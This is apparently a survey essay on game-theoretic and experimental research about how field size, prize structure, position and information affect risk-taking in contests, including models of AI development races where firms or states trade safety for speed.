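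1/4 + arcsin(s²/(s² + 1)) / (2π)

with the arcsine in radians. This is one third when s is 1 and 40 percent when s is 2. It approaches one half as s grows, since an enormously variable result lands either above all the rivals' results or below them.

The riskier method may also ruin the contender. If ruin is no worse than losing, the gamble is worth taking as long as the added chance of ruin is below 1 minus the ratio of the old chance of winning to the new one. If ruin is twice as bad for the contender as winning is good, as in the first section's gamble, the limit is much lower.

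| Contenders | Chance of winning if nobody gambles | Chance for a lone gambler with s = 2 | Ruin accepted if no worse than losing | Ruin accepted if it costs twice the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 31% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 58% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 91% | 4.8% |

In a very large field, a contender that can lose only the contest will accept almost any risk. A contender that also fears a disaster accepts more risk as the field grows to ten or twenty, then slightly less as it grows further, because the gamble adds fewer percentage points to its chance of winning. Somebody wins the prize whether or not anyone gambles, so for the contenders as a group, the gamble only changes who wins. A gamble that helps one contender is therefore reckless if it adds any chance of a shared disaster, unless the riskier method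 also produces something the others value.

The advantage disappears if everyone gambles. Suppose that each of ten contenders can double its standard deviation by accepting a 20 percent chance of ruin, and that ruin is no worse than losing. A lone gambler would win 19 percent of the time instead of 10. If all ten gamble, each wins 10 percent of the time again, and on average two are ruined. Each still has a reason to gamble, because a contender that was the only one to stay cautious would win only about 4 percent of the time.

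### When other places are worth something

With three contenders, gambling raises a contender's chances of finishing first and last by the same amount and lowers its chance of finishing second by twice that amount. If second place is worth half as much as first, these changes cancel and gambling gains nothing. If second place is worth a quarter as much, the gambler with s = 2 accepts a 7 percent chance of ruin, compared with 16 percent when second place is worth nothing. In a field of ten, however, a second prize worth half the first lowers the accepted chance of ruin only from 58 to 47 percent, because finishing second among ten also requires a result far above the average.

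Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, give a rule for contests in which a fixed proportion of the contestants win. Contestants benefit from more variability when fewer than half of them win, and from less when more than half do. This is still the best strategy when all the contestants can adjust their variability. Five equal prizes in a field of ten would therefore remove the incentive to gamble.

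They also find that when there are few winners, a contestant gains by making its result less correlated with the others'. Suppose nine contestants use the same method and always get identical results. A tenth that copies them has a one in ten chance of winning, but one that uses an independent method with the same average and spread would beat all nine half the time. A large field can therefore encourage originality without making anyone's method more dangerous.

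*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) also found that the prize structure mattered, in an experiment with groups of three. Each participant could pay to raise the average of a random score, its spread, or both. Theory predicted that participants would invest 10 out of a possible 30 in spread when the winner took all 360 Danish crowns, and nothing under three schemes that also paid the runner-up. Participants did invest substantially in spread under winner-take-all. They invested less under the other schemes, though the drop was smaller than predicted. Winner-take-all did not significantly increase effort, and participants liked it least.

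A race for decisive power is close to winner-take-all, because the winner can decide what a state that comes second keeps. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a company that comes second keeps its own customers.

### What theories of risk-taking assume

The normal distribution is symmetrical, but many real gambles are not. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) shows that this asymmetry matters most in small groups. In one of its examples, a safe option always scores 1, while a long shot scores 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. Against one safe rival, the long shot wins a third of the time, while playing safe would win half. Against three safe rivals, the long shot still wins a third of the time, but playing safe would win only a quarter. Another gamble with the same average scores 1.5 two times in three and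 0 otherwise, so it wins two-thirds of the time against one safe rival.

Dekel and Scotchmer study which choices spread through inheritance, rather than which ones a calculating player would make. In their model, only the winner of each group has offspring, and they inherit its choice. Risk-taking does not generally spread when the groups are small. When there are many large groups, each with its own contest, the choice that spreads is the one most likely to produce extremely high results.

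The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose one option is equally likely to score 1 or 2, and another is equally likely to score 0 or 2. In a huge field somebody almost always scores 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly affects who wins. But in a large enough population, an option takes over if it can produce scores that the alternative can never reach.

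Seel and Strack (2013) instead model a winner-take-all contest among any number of strategic contestants. Each contestant privately watches the value of a project rise and fall at random and decides when to stop. A project that falls to zero is finished, and the highest final value wins. Embrey, Seel and Reiss based a laboratory task on this model in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*.

In the simplest case, each contestant's project starts with a value of 1 and neither gains nor loses value on average. In equilibrium, a project ends at or below a value x with probability (x/n)^(1/(n−1)), where n is the number of contestants and x is at most n. Each contestant's chance of losing more than half the starting value is then 25 percent with two contestants, 41 percent with three and 72 percent with ten.

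Even two equal contestants gamble here, because they can choose lopsided gambles. If the rival stopped at 1, a contestant could win nine times out of ten by taking a gamble with a 90 percent chance of about 1.11 and a 10 percent chance of zero. A larger field makes the gambles more extreme. Contestants may even continue with projects that lose value on average, since a modest final value would probably lose the contest.

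Hvide (2002) also finds a problem when there are only two contestants of equal ability. They choose both their effort and the spread of their results, and they can increase the spread without penalty. According to Andersson and colleagues, rewarding the top performer then leads to low average performance and high spread. When luck largely decides the result, extra effort hardly changes who wins, so neither contestant has much reason to work hard.

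Other models give different results for effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that when contestants choose their own risks, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most expected effort under a wide range of cost assumptions. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) concludes that allowing fair gambles can raise both the effort and the earnings of contestants who compete for a single prize. But these benefits go to the contestants and the contest's organiser, and a gamble would still do harm if outsiders shared the ruin.

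### Contenders that have fallen behind

A contender's position can make gambling attractive even when it has only one rival. The table shows how doubling the standard deviation of a contender's results changes its chance of winning when its average result is one standard deviation below its rivals', equal to theirs, or one standard deviation above.

| Position | Against one rival | Against nine rivals |
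|---|---|---|
| Behind | 24% → 33% | 2% → 12% |
| Level | 50% → 50% | 10% → 24% |
| Ahead | 76% → 67% | 34% → 41% |

With only one rival, gambling helps a contender that is behind and hurts one that is ahead. With nine equal rivals, it helps even the leader, because one of the nine will probably beat the leader's usual result. A contest between two unequal contenders may therefore involve more gambling than one among three equals. A contender one standard deviation behind its only rival would accept a 27 percent chance of ruin, while each of three equals would accept 16 percent if the other two did not gamble.

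Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler reach a similar rule in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (2004). A contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, although intermediate levels are sometimes best. In Rtischev's sailing example, the boat that is behind may take a different course, even one it expects to be slower, because following the leader would probably keep it behind. A laggard's gamble can also lead a contender that was content with its position to gamble. In a model by Aron and Lazear that Rtischev describes, a trailing firm starts developing a risky substitute for the current product, which leads the market leader to pursue the substitute too.

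*Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models how the number of contestants and their positions in the contest affect risk-taking. Contestants can work faster, which raises their best possible performance but causes more mistakes, so their average performance stays the same. Those behind always work faster than they would without a prize, while the leaders may speed up or slow down. When the gap between leaders and followers is small, adding contestants makes all of them work faster.

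Their review of earlier studies includes fund managers who switch to riskier assets when their funds underperform, and athletes who take more risks when they are trailing. Wars fit this pattern less well, since the weakest state started none of the central wars in Motin's three-power systems. A state that is far behind may have the most to gain from a gamble but be unable to attempt one.

### An AI race between two people

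Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online, and each played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

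Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback that would wipe out all of a winner's earnings. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A few Unsafe rounds could therefore be very profitable. With a 90 percent maximum, a player that chose Unsafe once in a nine-round race against a rival that always chose Safe would win, with a 10 percent risk of a setback. Its average payoff would be about 99 units, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe and about 12 for choosing Unsafe every time.

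The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent and found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate lottery task did not predict their choices either.

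The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, with p-values just under 0.05. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and it had a larger share of South Africans (67 of 97 members, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group). The differences between the risk levels were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

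The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one regression, after both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant in a version that left out participants' first choices, and in simpler versions a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. All these analyses were exploratory.

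The experiment is also a poor test of the effect of a larger field. Every race had two competitors, and the setback harmed only the person who took the risk. Unsafe choices guaranteed a gain in speed rather than making the gain more variable, so the game is closer to models in which competitors give up safety to go faster.

### Tests that change the number of competitors

In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) had participants compete in groups of two or eight for a prize of 1,000 units. Participants each opened some of 100 boxes. Ninety-nine of the boxes each added a green chip to their score, but one held a red chip that erased their whole score and cost them 50 units. Opening 40 boxes meant a 40 percent chance of finding the red chip. In some groups the highest score won, while in others each person's chance of winning was proportional to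 their score, so a small lead mattered much less.

| Rule for winning | Players | Predicted boxes opened | Actual boxes opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance proportional to score | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| Chance proportional to score | 8 | 38 | 35 |
| Highest score wins | 2 | 45 | 38 |
| Highest score wins | 8 | 61 | 51 |

In Spadoni and Potters's experiment, the larger groups took significantly more risk only when the highest score won. This supports the mechanism, since having many rivals should matter most when a small lead decides the contest. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six groups of eight under each rule. When the highest score won, people took less risk than predicted, even in groups of eight.

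Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) likewise found that participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants. But Andersson and colleagues point out that any risk-taking in that experiment was excessive, so the additional risks were mistakes in the sense used here, not reckless acts that benefited the person who took them. Fewer than 10 percent of participants in the most competitive tournament played the best strategy in the first rounds. Many copied the previous round's winner, and removing information about the winner's choice reduced risk-taking. A larger field may therefore increase gambling partly because participants see and copy its winners, who tend to be people who gambled and were lucky.

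Professional sport provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Gürtler and colleagues studied 130 World Cup races in biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, between the 2016/17 and 2021/22 seasons. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but leads to more missed shots. Athletes skied the last stretch before the final shooting faster when more competitors were close by and when the nearest ones were closer. The main results held after adjusting for the risk preferences that athletes reported in a survey.

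These races paid prize money to the top 20 finishers, so the effect does not depend on a single prize. Nearby competitors may also help an athlete ski faster by setting the pace or blocking the wind, which could explain part of the effect. The study measures the number of nearby rivals rather than the number of entrants, so it is better evidence about crowding among close competitors than about the size of the field.

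## Races in which only the winner's caution matters

A competitor can also get ahead by skipping precautions. If only the first finished system can do great harm, skipping them matters only if that team wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. In this model, whether more teams make the race more dangerous depends on what the teams know about their own and one another's strength.

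### How the race works

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 percent instead of 40 percent.

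The value of μ determines how much carelessness can make up for weakness. A team that drops all precautions adds 1 to its score. That is enough for the weakest possible team to catch the strongest when μ is 1, but it closes only a fifth of the gap between them when μ is 5.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's win than its own. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's win is as bad to the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

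In equilibrium the strongest team always wins, as it would if every team took complete precautions, so the teams risk a disaster without changing who wins. Skipping precautions is reckless here because each team gains by skipping them when the others do, but every team would be at least as well off if none did.

### When no team knows its own capability

Armstrong and colleagues first consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

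With nothing to distinguish them, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase is the same for any number of teams, because a larger field makes a team less likely to be near the front but gives it more rivals to overtake. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

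s = μ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Adding teams doesn't change the first part of this calculation, but it reduces the expected harm from each team's carelessness, which matters only if that team wins, because each team is less likely to win. With enmity at 1, the risks are as follows.

| Teams | Risk if μ = 1 | Risk if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
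| 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 70% |

When μ is 1, each new team adds less risk than the one before. When μ is 3, teams take complete precautions if there are three or fewer of them, but all start cutting corners when a fourth joins.

Having more rivals also makes it much harder for a team to win if it alone is careful. With μ and e both at 1, a completely safe team would win one time in eight against one rival that chooses a safety level of 0.5, but only about one time in 16,000 against four rivals that each choose 0.2.

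### When each team knows only its own capability

More realistically, rivals keep their capabilities secret, so each team chooses its level of safety, s, based on its own capability, x. Stronger teams can be safer and still compete. In equilibrium, a team chooses s = kx, up to a maximum of 1, where k depends on enmity and the number of teams.

To find k, consider a team that lowers its safety by ε. Each extra unit of capability adds only 1 − k to a rival's score, because the rival spends the rest on safety. The cut therefore overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) stronger, and it raises the team's chance of winning by a proportion (n − 1)ε/((1 − k)x). Winning is worth kx × e more than losing to a near-equal rival. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the extra danger, ε, gives

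k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1)

A team takes complete precautions once its capability reaches e(n − 1) + 1, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. With enmity at 0.5, that threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team with a given capability is either less careful or equally careful when there are five teams instead of two.

If μ is 1, nobody reaches either level, and going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. But if μ is 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

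| With μ = 5 and e = 0.5 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capability below which a team cuts corners | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that a given team is below it | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that the winner is below it | 9% | 8% |
| Average risk from such a winner | 33% | 17% |
| Overall risk | 3.0% | 1.3% |

In the larger field of five teams, more teams cut corners, but they rarely win because at least one of the five is usually strong. When a team that cuts corners does win, it tends to be one of the stronger ones and to cut fewer corners. This reduction in risk depends entirely on the assumption that the losers' carelessness harms nobody.

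The benefit of extra teams is also limited. Five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, and by then the risk with two teams has already fallen to 5 percent. Even in this version of the model, the most favourable one, adding teams eventually raises the risk, because the capability at which teams feel safe enough to take full precautions keeps rising as their number grows. With μ at 5, the risk is lowest with four or five teams, returns to nearly 3 percent with seven, and climbs to 10 percent with nine and 55 percent with twenty.

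### When teams know everyone's capability

If capabilities are public, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Losing would give it only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it would cut its safety level and overtake the leader. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.4, because the second team would then have to go just below 0.2 to win but would get 0.2 by losing.

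In general the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. On average the gap is μ/(n + 1), a third of the whole range of capability with two teams but only a sixth with five. Additional teams always increase the risk here, because they crowd the front of the race. When μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). For larger μ it is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

where the last term corrects for gaps so large that the leader takes complete precautions. With enmity at 0.5, the three versions of the race compare as follows.

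| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally makes the race more dangerous, but note that public knowledge can be safer than private when both μ and enmity are low. As μ grows, private knowledge becomes safer. It creates risk only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely, while the risk with public knowledge requires only that the top two teams be close.

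### What happens when luck counts

In these results the team with the higher score wins even if its lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this assumption in a two-state model. Each state's chance of winning is proportional to exp(m × its score), so a larger m makes a lead more decisive. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. In the 2013 model, m is effectively infinite.

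Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck largely decides the outcome, giving up safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and as decisiveness (m) approaches zero, neither state takes any risk. With no information or only private information, the risk always rises with m until it reaches its maximum. With public information, it rises steeply in their simulations, then falls slightly at very high values of m.

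They also find that information about rivals is not always harmful. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Two states that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut corners in a highly decisive race, but that reason fades quickly as luck becomes more important. States that know they are far apart in strength can both relax, but a state that doesn't know its rival's strength can't tell when that is safe.

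The value of μ matters as much as decisiveness. At infinite m, where the 2013 formulas apply, the risk in that example is 49 percent whether knowledge of capability is private or public. If μ were 5, the risk would be 5 percent with private knowledge and 17 percent with public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that ignorance of one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it.

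Their model has only two states, so it doesn't show how luck changes the effect of adding competitors. A simple extension suggests that luck weakens this effect. If n equally capable teams compete under the same rule with enmity at 1, each chooses a safety level of n/(m(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

| Teams | Risk with luck (m = 4, equal capabilities) | Risk without luck (μ = 1, capabilities unknown) |
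|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 80% |
| 100 | 75% | 99% |

When luck helps decide the winner, dropping precautions multiplies a team's chance of winning. With a hundred teams, that chance is tiny to begin with, so both the gain and the expected harm from dropping precautions shrink, and the risk levels off instead of approaching certainty.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's caution matters. They let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, as when both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous, regardless of what the states know. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and the loser, which tends to be the weaker and less careful state, contributes more of the danger. With infinite m, unknown capabilities, and μ and enmity at 1,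 equal weights halve each state's safety and raise the risk from 50 to 75 percent. In Polborn's and Gan's separate models, any competitor can cause the disaster.

Enmity and differences in caution make a race more dangerous. When decisiveness is high or the loser's precautions count nearly as much as the winner's, a race can reach its maximum danger even when enmity is low. If one state is less worried about a disaster than the other, the more cautious state also cuts its precautions to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to do this when they race against autocracies.

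### Evidence from past technology races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing that it had them, and the American air force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

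Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims of a lead. But the Soviet Union had no lead to prove. Honest disclosure might still have slowed the race by showing the Americans that they weren't behind.

The space race illustrates public knowledge between close rivals. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a small gap with a capable leader, but that description is strained because South Africa was decades behind the superpowers.

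The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast much more accurately how long the work would take. They spent heavily to speed it up, and the Americans later went ahead with the first test despite fears that it would ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

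These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations rather than as a test. They mostly involve two leading rivals, so they provide little evidence about races with more competitors. The risks also differed greatly in kind. A rocket that exploded on the launch pad threatened hardly anyone outside the programme, while a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone.

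### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, every new team brings its own capability, so a larger field tends to have a stronger winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model more firms sharing the same total resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down.

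An industry with 12 units of computing power could consist of two firms with 6 each or six firms with 2 each. If each of the two firms puts half of its share into speed, 6 units go to speed and 6 to safety. If each of the six firms puts three-quarters of its share into speed, 9 units go to speed and 3 to safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms mean more risk because of this kind of shift from safety to speed.

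In the 2013 model, adding teams can lower the risk, but it can raise the risk if the teams must share a fixed pool of talent. With private knowledge and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowered the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent when μ stayed at 5. If the five teams had to share the talent of the original two, so that μ fell from 5 to 2, the risk would rise to 44 percent. The effect of new competitors therefore depends heavily on whether they bring additional money, chips and researchers or take them from existing teams.

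Once the number of firms in the model exceeds the critical number, a firm no longer expects to gain from the technology's arrival. According to Dziuda in UChicago Harris (2026), firms still race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A simplified example shows how such a number can arise. Suppose the winner gains 1 if its system works, and a disaster reduces every firm's payoff by 2. If the first system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, each of N equal firms has an expected payoff of 0.9/N − 0.2, which is +0.025 with four firms and −0.02 with five. But if one of the five withdrew while the others continued, its expected payoff would fall to −0.2, because it would still face the risk of disaster with no chance of winning. The example assumes that the risk doesn't depend on the number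 of firms. If a fourth firm raised it to 12 percent, four would already be too many.

Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster at arrival depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make the race safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability.

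Fudenberg and Koh describe this model as adding market structure to the static race of Armstrong and colleagues. In a static race, each team chooses its precautions once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model of two firms, if both are rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, they will push a dangerous technology only up to a limit. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument for such a limit extends to more than two firms. But if the two firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

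Being first may also be less valuable when latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may then hold back and let their rivals experiment, so that too few enter. In the paper's model, a race to the bottom occurs when the advantage of being first is large enough to make firms deploy too early, and it becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

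## Races in which any competitor can cause the disaster

In many races the losers' carelessness matters as well as the winner's. A laboratory that comes second can still release a germ, and a company with few customers can still lose control of its AI system. Extra competitors don't necessarily make such a race more dangerous, even though any of them could cause the disaster. Their effect depends on how the competitors' risks combine and on how much one competitor's choice changes the total risk.

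### One unknown limit for everyone

In Polborn's model, each of N players decides how much power, x, to allow its version of a new technology. Allowing more power makes the technology stronger in competition but also more dangerous. Beyond some limit it destroys everyone, and nobody knows in advance where the limit lies. Because the limit is the same for all players, the chance of disaster depends only on the highest x that anyone chooses. If there is no disaster, a player with strength x wins the prize with probability

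x^α / (the sum of all the players' x^α)

where a higher α makes the contest more decisive. The prize is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a disaster costs every player 1. If π is 0.1, for example, the disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good.

The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere fits this model well. If a bomb of a certain size could ignite the atmosphere, it would do so whichever country built it, and a second bomb of the same size would add no risk. Polborn also suggests a less extreme case, in which criminal gangs fight over a city and the government cracks down on all of them if the violence passes some unknown level.

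In this model every player ends up choosing the same x. Suppose α is 1, one player chooses 8, and another chooses 10. The more cautious player wins 44 percent of the time. By moving up to 10 it would win half the time at no extra risk, because if the limit is below 10, its rival will cause the disaster anyway. How low the shared x can be depends on the player that values the prize most, since that player is the first to be tempted to go higher.

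A player can therefore raise the risk alone but cannot lower it alone, so everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally coordinate on it. If players choose one after another, it is the only equilibrium that remains. Players who choose simultaneously and distrust one another could do much worse.

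### Why two players may be the worst case

A single developer would choose a safer level than two competing players, but adding more players beyond two makes the safest equilibrium safer. This is because slightly loosening restrictions seldom changes who wins a large contest, while a player would lose just as much by dying however many rivals it has. If α is 30, a player that raises its strength by 1 percent increases its chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent against one equal rival, but only from 10 to 13 percent against nine.

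A weaker effect works in the other direction. Each player in a large field will probably lose, so it expects less from survival and has slightly less to protect. Polborn shows that this effect cannot reverse the result if π is at most 1. He considers this condition mild because a player with π = 1 would accept an even chance of the prize or death. If π were 2, his formula would give a slightly higher risk with three players than with two.

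When the chance of disaster rises in proportion to x, the formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With π at 0.1 and α at 30, this is 42 percent for two players, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten.

However, the formula comes from a first-order condition, which tests only whether a player would gain by changing x very slightly. A player might still gain from a larger change. Raising x by 10 percent increases its chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent against one rival, and from 10 to 66 percent against nine, which is a bigger increase. With ten players and a risk of 21 percent, a player that raised its x by 10 percent would improve its expected payoff from −0.203 to −0.181, so 21 percent is not an equilibrium.

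To find the lowest risk that players can sustain, suppose that one of them multiplies its x by t, which is above 1. Its chance of winning becomes q = t^α/(N − 1 + t^α), and the risk of disaster rises from r to tr. It has no reason to do this if

(1 − r)π/N − r ≥ (1 − tr)πq − tr

Collecting the terms in r gives

r ≥ π(q − 1/N) / [(t − 1) + π(tq − 1/N)]

and the lowest sustainable risk is the largest value of the right-hand side for any t above 1. Polborn states the general condition but uses the first-order formula for his example. The last two columns below are the author's own calculation from the general condition, not figures from his paper.

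| Players | Risk by the formula | Risk when players can make any change | Most tempting increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% | very small |
| 3 | 39% | 40% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% | 6% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 25% | 22% |

The risk is still highest with two players, but going from two to ten lowers it by only about 7 percentage points instead of 21. The correction makes less difference when the contest is less decisive. With α at 3, the risks for two, five and ten players are 6.7, 4.7 and 3.4 percent, while the formula gives 6.7, 4.5 and 2.6 percent. Decisiveness affects the risk far more than the number of players does here, since raising α from 3 to 30 increases the two-player risk sixfold.

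The benefit of extra players depends on all of them facing the same limit. If each player's technology had its own hidden flaw, unrelated to the others', ten players would be more dangerous than two that took the same precautions. If each had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 percent with two players and 65 percent with ten. AI developers that train similar systems by similar methods may face nearly the same limit, while developers with very different designs could fail for separate reasons.

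### When each developer controls only part of the hazard

Gan models frontier AI developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A disaster at any one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain.

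Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risk at each level. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only add risk, and even developers acting together would not slow down. In Gan's main case, the learning outweighs the extra exposure, so delay makes a disaster less likely.

The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, so the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). V is how much H falls if every developer takes one more month. Gan defines a developer's hurdle as the smallest V for which it will accept a month's delay. In the main case, V is larger when developers are moving faster, so a developer with a higher hurdle ends up moving faster.

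The hurdle depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the discount rate, the proportion of value lost by waiting a month.
- κ is decisiveness. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. This is a different quantity from Polborn's π.

If one developer alone delays by a month, it removes only V/N of hazard, because it is the source of one Nth of the total. It loses r by arriving later. It also becomes less likely to win. In an even race its chance of winning is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers this by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). The developer expects to receive one Nth of the industry's value, of which the prize is a share π, so the lower chance costs it κ(N − 1)π/N as a proportion of what it expects. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N.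 Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main case has three developers, with r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If the developers chose a single speed together, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent a month, because they would take the whole hazard into account and none would lose ground to another.

The hurdle rises with the number of developers. Each newcomer also has a business that it keeps if it loses, so the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but the number of rivals to overtake grows faster than that share shrinks. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The probability of disaster is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

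These probabilities rest on assumed inputs, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. One input is the 75 percent figure, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. Gan then sets κ so that three developers choose exactly that speed. The result is the same for four developers as for five because in both cases they devote the maximum share of computing power, 95 percent, to capability research, while the other 5 percent is fixed for safety.

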